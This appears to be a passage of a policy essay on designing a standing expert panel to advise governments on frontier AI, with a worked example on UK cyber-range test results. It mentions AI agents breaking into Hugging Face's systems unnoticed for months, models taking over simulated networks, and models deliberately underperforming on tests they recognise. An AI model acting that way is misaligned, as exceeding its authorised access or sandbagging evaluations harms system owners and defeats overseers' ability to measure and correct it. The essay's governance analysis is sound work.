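LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on the day it was introduced. Unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Party leaders were lukewarm. The Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, said he was looking to the committee's chairman for AI legislation, and Lieu agreed with Trahan about the urgency but thought the proposal lacked enough support.

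### Two designs from outside government

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), working with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposed a design in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, four months before the UN created its panel. They wanted scientists to write the reports and governments to have a limited say over them. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would serve two-year terms, and anyone employed or substantially paid by a government or an AI company could not join. The committee's four working groups could each include up to three people with industry ties. A council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly, would sit above the experts.

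Each working group would publish a report and then an update six months later, with extra reports when something important happened. It would release a preliminary draft as soon as two-thirds of the group approved it, and a final version after consulting the expert committee. The committee would combine these reports into an annual report that included every credible position on disputed points.

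The council of states could then amend that report, but each amendment would need a two-thirds majority, or 27 of 40 votes. A state that lost could record its dissent in a footnote. This is a good way to avoid the problem with line-by-line approval at the climate panel, where one government can hold up a sentence. The design still has a weakness, because approving the whole report would also take a two-thirds majority, so 14 states without the votes to amend the findings could still block them.

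The General Assembly chose a simpler arrangement, with no council of states above the experts, so its panel can publish without governments' approval. But the Assembly gave up the main benefit Morse and colleagues hoped for, that governments would feel bound by a text they had voted on.

The other design leaves out governments. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every AI company publicly answer three questions: who inside the organisation can stop a training run or a release, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. Each answer would have to include a named person, a date, a number, and a power to stop that somebody has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has. A small independent body would publish the answers and judge which meet these requirements.

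The body would have five to seven members, drawn from AI safety research, public health, investment, law and a sector that uses AI. Nobody it judges could be a member. Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove a member. Laboratories and investors would pay into a common fund, and no contributor could provide more than 20 per cent of it. The body would publish its first judgments within eight weeks of the deadline for answers, update them every six months, and issue emergency statements after an incident. It would dissolve if nobody took part within two years.

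The cap on contributions means that at least five organisations must pay. Rosenbacke and colleagues name five laboratories that they think should go first, so if one refused, an investor would have to replace it. The body would not inspect any models. It could check whether a company has a named person with authority to stop a release, but not whether that person understood the test results. Its rules on money and removal are still the most careful of any proposal here. Three of the four co-authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they might gain if the idea spread.

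### A composite design

Judging by the history of commissions, none of these proposals has every feature an advisory body should have. A government could combine them in a standing panel created by statute, but it would need to add some features that none of them includes.

The panel would write short evidence notes quickly and take longer over questions of value. After an important event, three or four members and the staff would have three weeks to describe what a model did, how sure they are and what they could not check. The whole panel, with a citizens' group meeting alongside it, would spend up to a year on a question such as how much extra risk of cyberattack people should accept in return for better automated defence. The 1997 cloning commission had time only for the first kind of work. Publishing a preliminary draft of each note, as Morse and colleagues suggest, would let outside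 specialists correct it while officials were still reading it.

Facts and values do not separate perfectly. Critics of the UN panel's September brief objected more to its wording than to its facts. An evidence note should therefore describe only what a system did and leave questions of responsibility to the slower process.

Staggered terms only partly protect a panel from presidential control. A president who fills every seat as it falls vacant would choose two-thirds of the members in four years if terms last six years, and half if they last eight. Terms long enough to keep a president from choosing a majority would leave members advising on AI with knowledge they acquired a decade earlier. It would be better for the president to choose half of the members and scientific academies the other half, all for staggered six-year terms, so that a president could fill only a third of the seats in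 one four-year term. Members would stay until their successors arrived, so that nobody could close the panel by leaving seats empty. Only the other members could remove a colleague, and only for breaking the rules on conflicts of interest or secrecy, which would prevent a mass dismissal like the one at the vaccine committee.

The panel also needs a right to developers' data. The law would require developers to send a short list of figures each quarter, including training computation, pretraining loss on a fixed test, results of dangerous-capability tests, and serious incidents. With these figures, members could have noticed the change of pace in OpenAI's pretraining months before the company published it. The FRONTIER Act would already collect some of this, and another bill would direct the federal government's AI testing centre to track how far AI is improving itself, according to the Office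 of Rep. Whitesides. To get other data, the panel would ask the agency that holds the legal powers, which would have two weeks to agree or refuse in writing. The EU lets only three members read the documents, and this panel should allow more.

The panel would report on a fixed date each year, so that someone reviews the rules even when nothing alarming has happened. It would also report after certain events. The law could name two kinds: a government tester finding that a model has passed a test no model had passed before, and a developer reporting a serious incident. A third of the members could also call for a note on their own judgment, to cover dangers the law had not anticipated.

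An official would then have 60 days to adopt a recommendation or publish reasons for refusing it, because agencies often don't respond unless they have to. The official could also adjust numerical limits without a new law, as long as they stayed within a range that legislators had set, such as a compute threshold between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. Training methods have improved fast enough that a tenfold range might last a little over two years, so legislators would still have to reconsider the range.

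Each adjustment, and the panel itself, would have a sunset clause. Unless the official renewed an adjusted number, it would expire after two years and the limit would return to the figure in the statute, so that some limit always applied. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes a similar time limit in the June draft that came before the FRONTIER Act, which would have restricted state AI laws for three years. The panel would need renewal every ten years, which is longer than any president can normally serve. The statute should also specify who takes over its duties if the panel lapses, to avoid a repeat of the freeze on IVF research funding that followed the closing of the Ethics Advisory Board.

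### A worked example: the British test networks

The UK AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can take them over. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network, unaided, in every run they completed. That network had no deliberate weaknesses. At the UN panel's rates, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow two to four times in the roughly seven months between the two results.

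The dates of the two results are real, but the bodies below are invented to show how their calendars would have worked. The example assumes that everyone knew of the first result by 30 April.

| Body | First report on the April result | First report on the December result |
|---|---|---|
| One-off commission appointed on 15 May 2026 for six months | 15 November 2026 | None, because it has closed |
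| Yearly panel reporting every 1 July | 1 July 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Yearly panel reporting every 3 February | 3 February 2027 | 3 February 2027 |
| Standing panel with 21 days to respond to an event | 21 May 2026 | 22 December 2026 |

The one-off commission, reporting in November, would have known about the small network and about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face's systems, and might well have recommended strict rules because of them. But unless the institute had shared unpublished results, the commission would also have had to write that no model was known to have beaten a well-defended network. That statement would have been wrong sixteen days later. A rule based on it, such as one requiring special safeguards only for models used against small businesses, would have been out of date before a legislator had drafted it, and the commission would have had no staff left to correct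 its report.

A panel reporting every July would have covered the April result promptly but taken seven months to cover the December one. The February panel would have covered both, but officials would have had no advice on the first result for nine months. The panel's editors would also have had to revise the text in December or miss the second result, as the first International AI Safety Report missed o3.

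In its note of 21 May, the standing panel could have reported that a model had taken over a small network with weak defences, advised organisations with similar networks, such as small firms and local councils, to fix known flaws first, and added that nobody had yet shown the same thing against a hardened network. It could also have asked developers for their internal test results. An official with 60 days to respond would have had to do so by 20 July. OpenAI learned from an audit that same month what its agents had been doing.

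The panel's note of 22 December would have had to avoid overstating the result. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. A real company with staff watching its systems would be harder to break into. The panel could have said all this and still reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, that an earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded, and that the institute thought the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models. It could have recommended that the duty to protect a model from misuse apply to any model that beats the hardest network.

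The official's answer would be due by 20 February 2027. If the change fell within the range set by law and took effect 30 days later, it would bind developers from 22 March, less than four months after the institute reported. If the one-off commission's advice became law as quickly as California's report did, it would take effect around the start of June 2027 and would rest mostly on evidence from before November.

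This example makes the standing panel look better than it should, because anyone choosing a trigger now already knows which tests mattered. Someone choosing in January 2026 might have picked a test that no model passed all year. The trigger also depended on the institute's access to new models, which American developers nearly withheld in September. Once models have beaten the hardest network, the trigger cannot work again until the institute builds a harder one, so the December note would also have had to ask for that.

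### Objections

These experts are unelected, and a standing panel with a right to data and the power to set deadlines has more influence than an ordinary adviser. Its evidence notes can in practice decide a question if the law attaches duties to what they report. The design limits the panel's power by leaving every binding decision to an official who answers to elected politicians, and by letting legislators set the range within which that official can change a number. It also has citizens as well as specialists consider disputes about acceptable risk. Since 1909, senior judges on Sweden's Council on Legislation have given public opinions on whether draft laws are sound. Rosenbacke and colleagues take the council as a model because ministers can ignore the judges but must do so publicly. Experts would still choose much of what officials pay attention to. Congress could balance that by letting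 its committees request notes, as they once did from the Office of Technology Assessment.

US courts might strike down some of this. Since 2024 judges have interpreted unclear statutes without deferring to the agencies that apply them, so Congress would have to explicitly grant the power to adjust a limit. The Supreme Court has been more permissive about the delegation itself. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it upheld a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. A private non-profit company estimates what the fund will need, and its estimate stands if the Federal Communications Commission does nothing for 14 days. The Court accepted this because the company only advises and the commission makes the final decision. It also rejected the argument that Congress had to put a numerical cap on the charges. If an official could move a compute threshold only between two stated figures,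 that power would be narrower than the one the Court allowed.

Protecting members from removal is the harder legal problem. Under the Court's 2025 ruling on health advisers, a panel that made binding decisions itself could probably not have members appointed and protected in this way. Keeping the panel advisory therefore makes this protection possible. Other countries do not have this constraint. Britain, for example, could give such a panel more power.

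Industry capture worries people at both ends of American politics. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, complained that technology executives write the laws that regulate them, and doubted that Congress "will ever bite the hand that feeds it", according to Newsweek. Baird's commission would give seats to AI developers, who would bring knowledge that the other members lack but would also vote on rules for their own products. The composite design would let developers testify but not vote. Its right to data also reduces the need for developers as members, because the body would receive their figures whether or not they had seats.

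That alone would not be enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that their supervisors, who would work inside the laboratories, would depend on the laboratories for access and often for the expertise to interpret what they saw. They also admit that many supervisors would have worked for a laboratory or would do so later. They suggest a cooling-off period before a supervisor can take a laboratory job, and a public record of every limit on access. Both measures would suit an advisory panel. The EU found 60 specialists while barring providers' employees, so the pool of independent experts is larger than developers sometimes suggest, though most of the best-paid experts will stay outside it.

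Governments also use commissions to put off decisions, and they could use an AI panel the same way. Baird tries to prevent this by calling for embedded reviewers and government safety checks at once, without waiting for the commission. Legislators could go further and pass an interim limit that stays in force until the panel reports, as Congress did with fetal research in 1974. Developers would then want the report on time. But they would also fight an interim limit harder than a commission, and a limit set without advice might be a bad one. Going without a panel could also lead to bad rules. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* warns that a political backlash against AI could produce poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Politicians who react to the next incident will write better rules if somebody has already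 done the groundwork.

People will also try to game the triggers. A developer could delay a test, split one model into several that each fall short, or describe an incident as routine. A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect their own measures to be gamed too. They write that rules "do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it", because somebody still has to define the event and check whether it has happened. They would fix in advance what counts as passing, have a supervisor keep the raw logs and audit a sample, and publish every change to the counting rules. The composite design adds a government tester, which needs no declaration from the developer once it has the model, and lets a third of the members act on suspicion alone.

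The panel could also respond to too many events. If it wrote a note on every minor incident, officials would stop reading the notes and the staff would have no time for other work. When the panel decides that an event does not need a full note, it could publish a one-paragraph statement instead, so that outsiders could check whether it was ignoring important events.

No trigger works if nobody recognises the event. Some of OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic from their agents in May 2026 but did not understand what it meant until the audit in July. A developer in that position would have had no known incident to report for those two months. Letting the panel's staff sample developers' logs would give them some chance of seeing such signs earlier, provided they could recognise what the company's engineers had missed.
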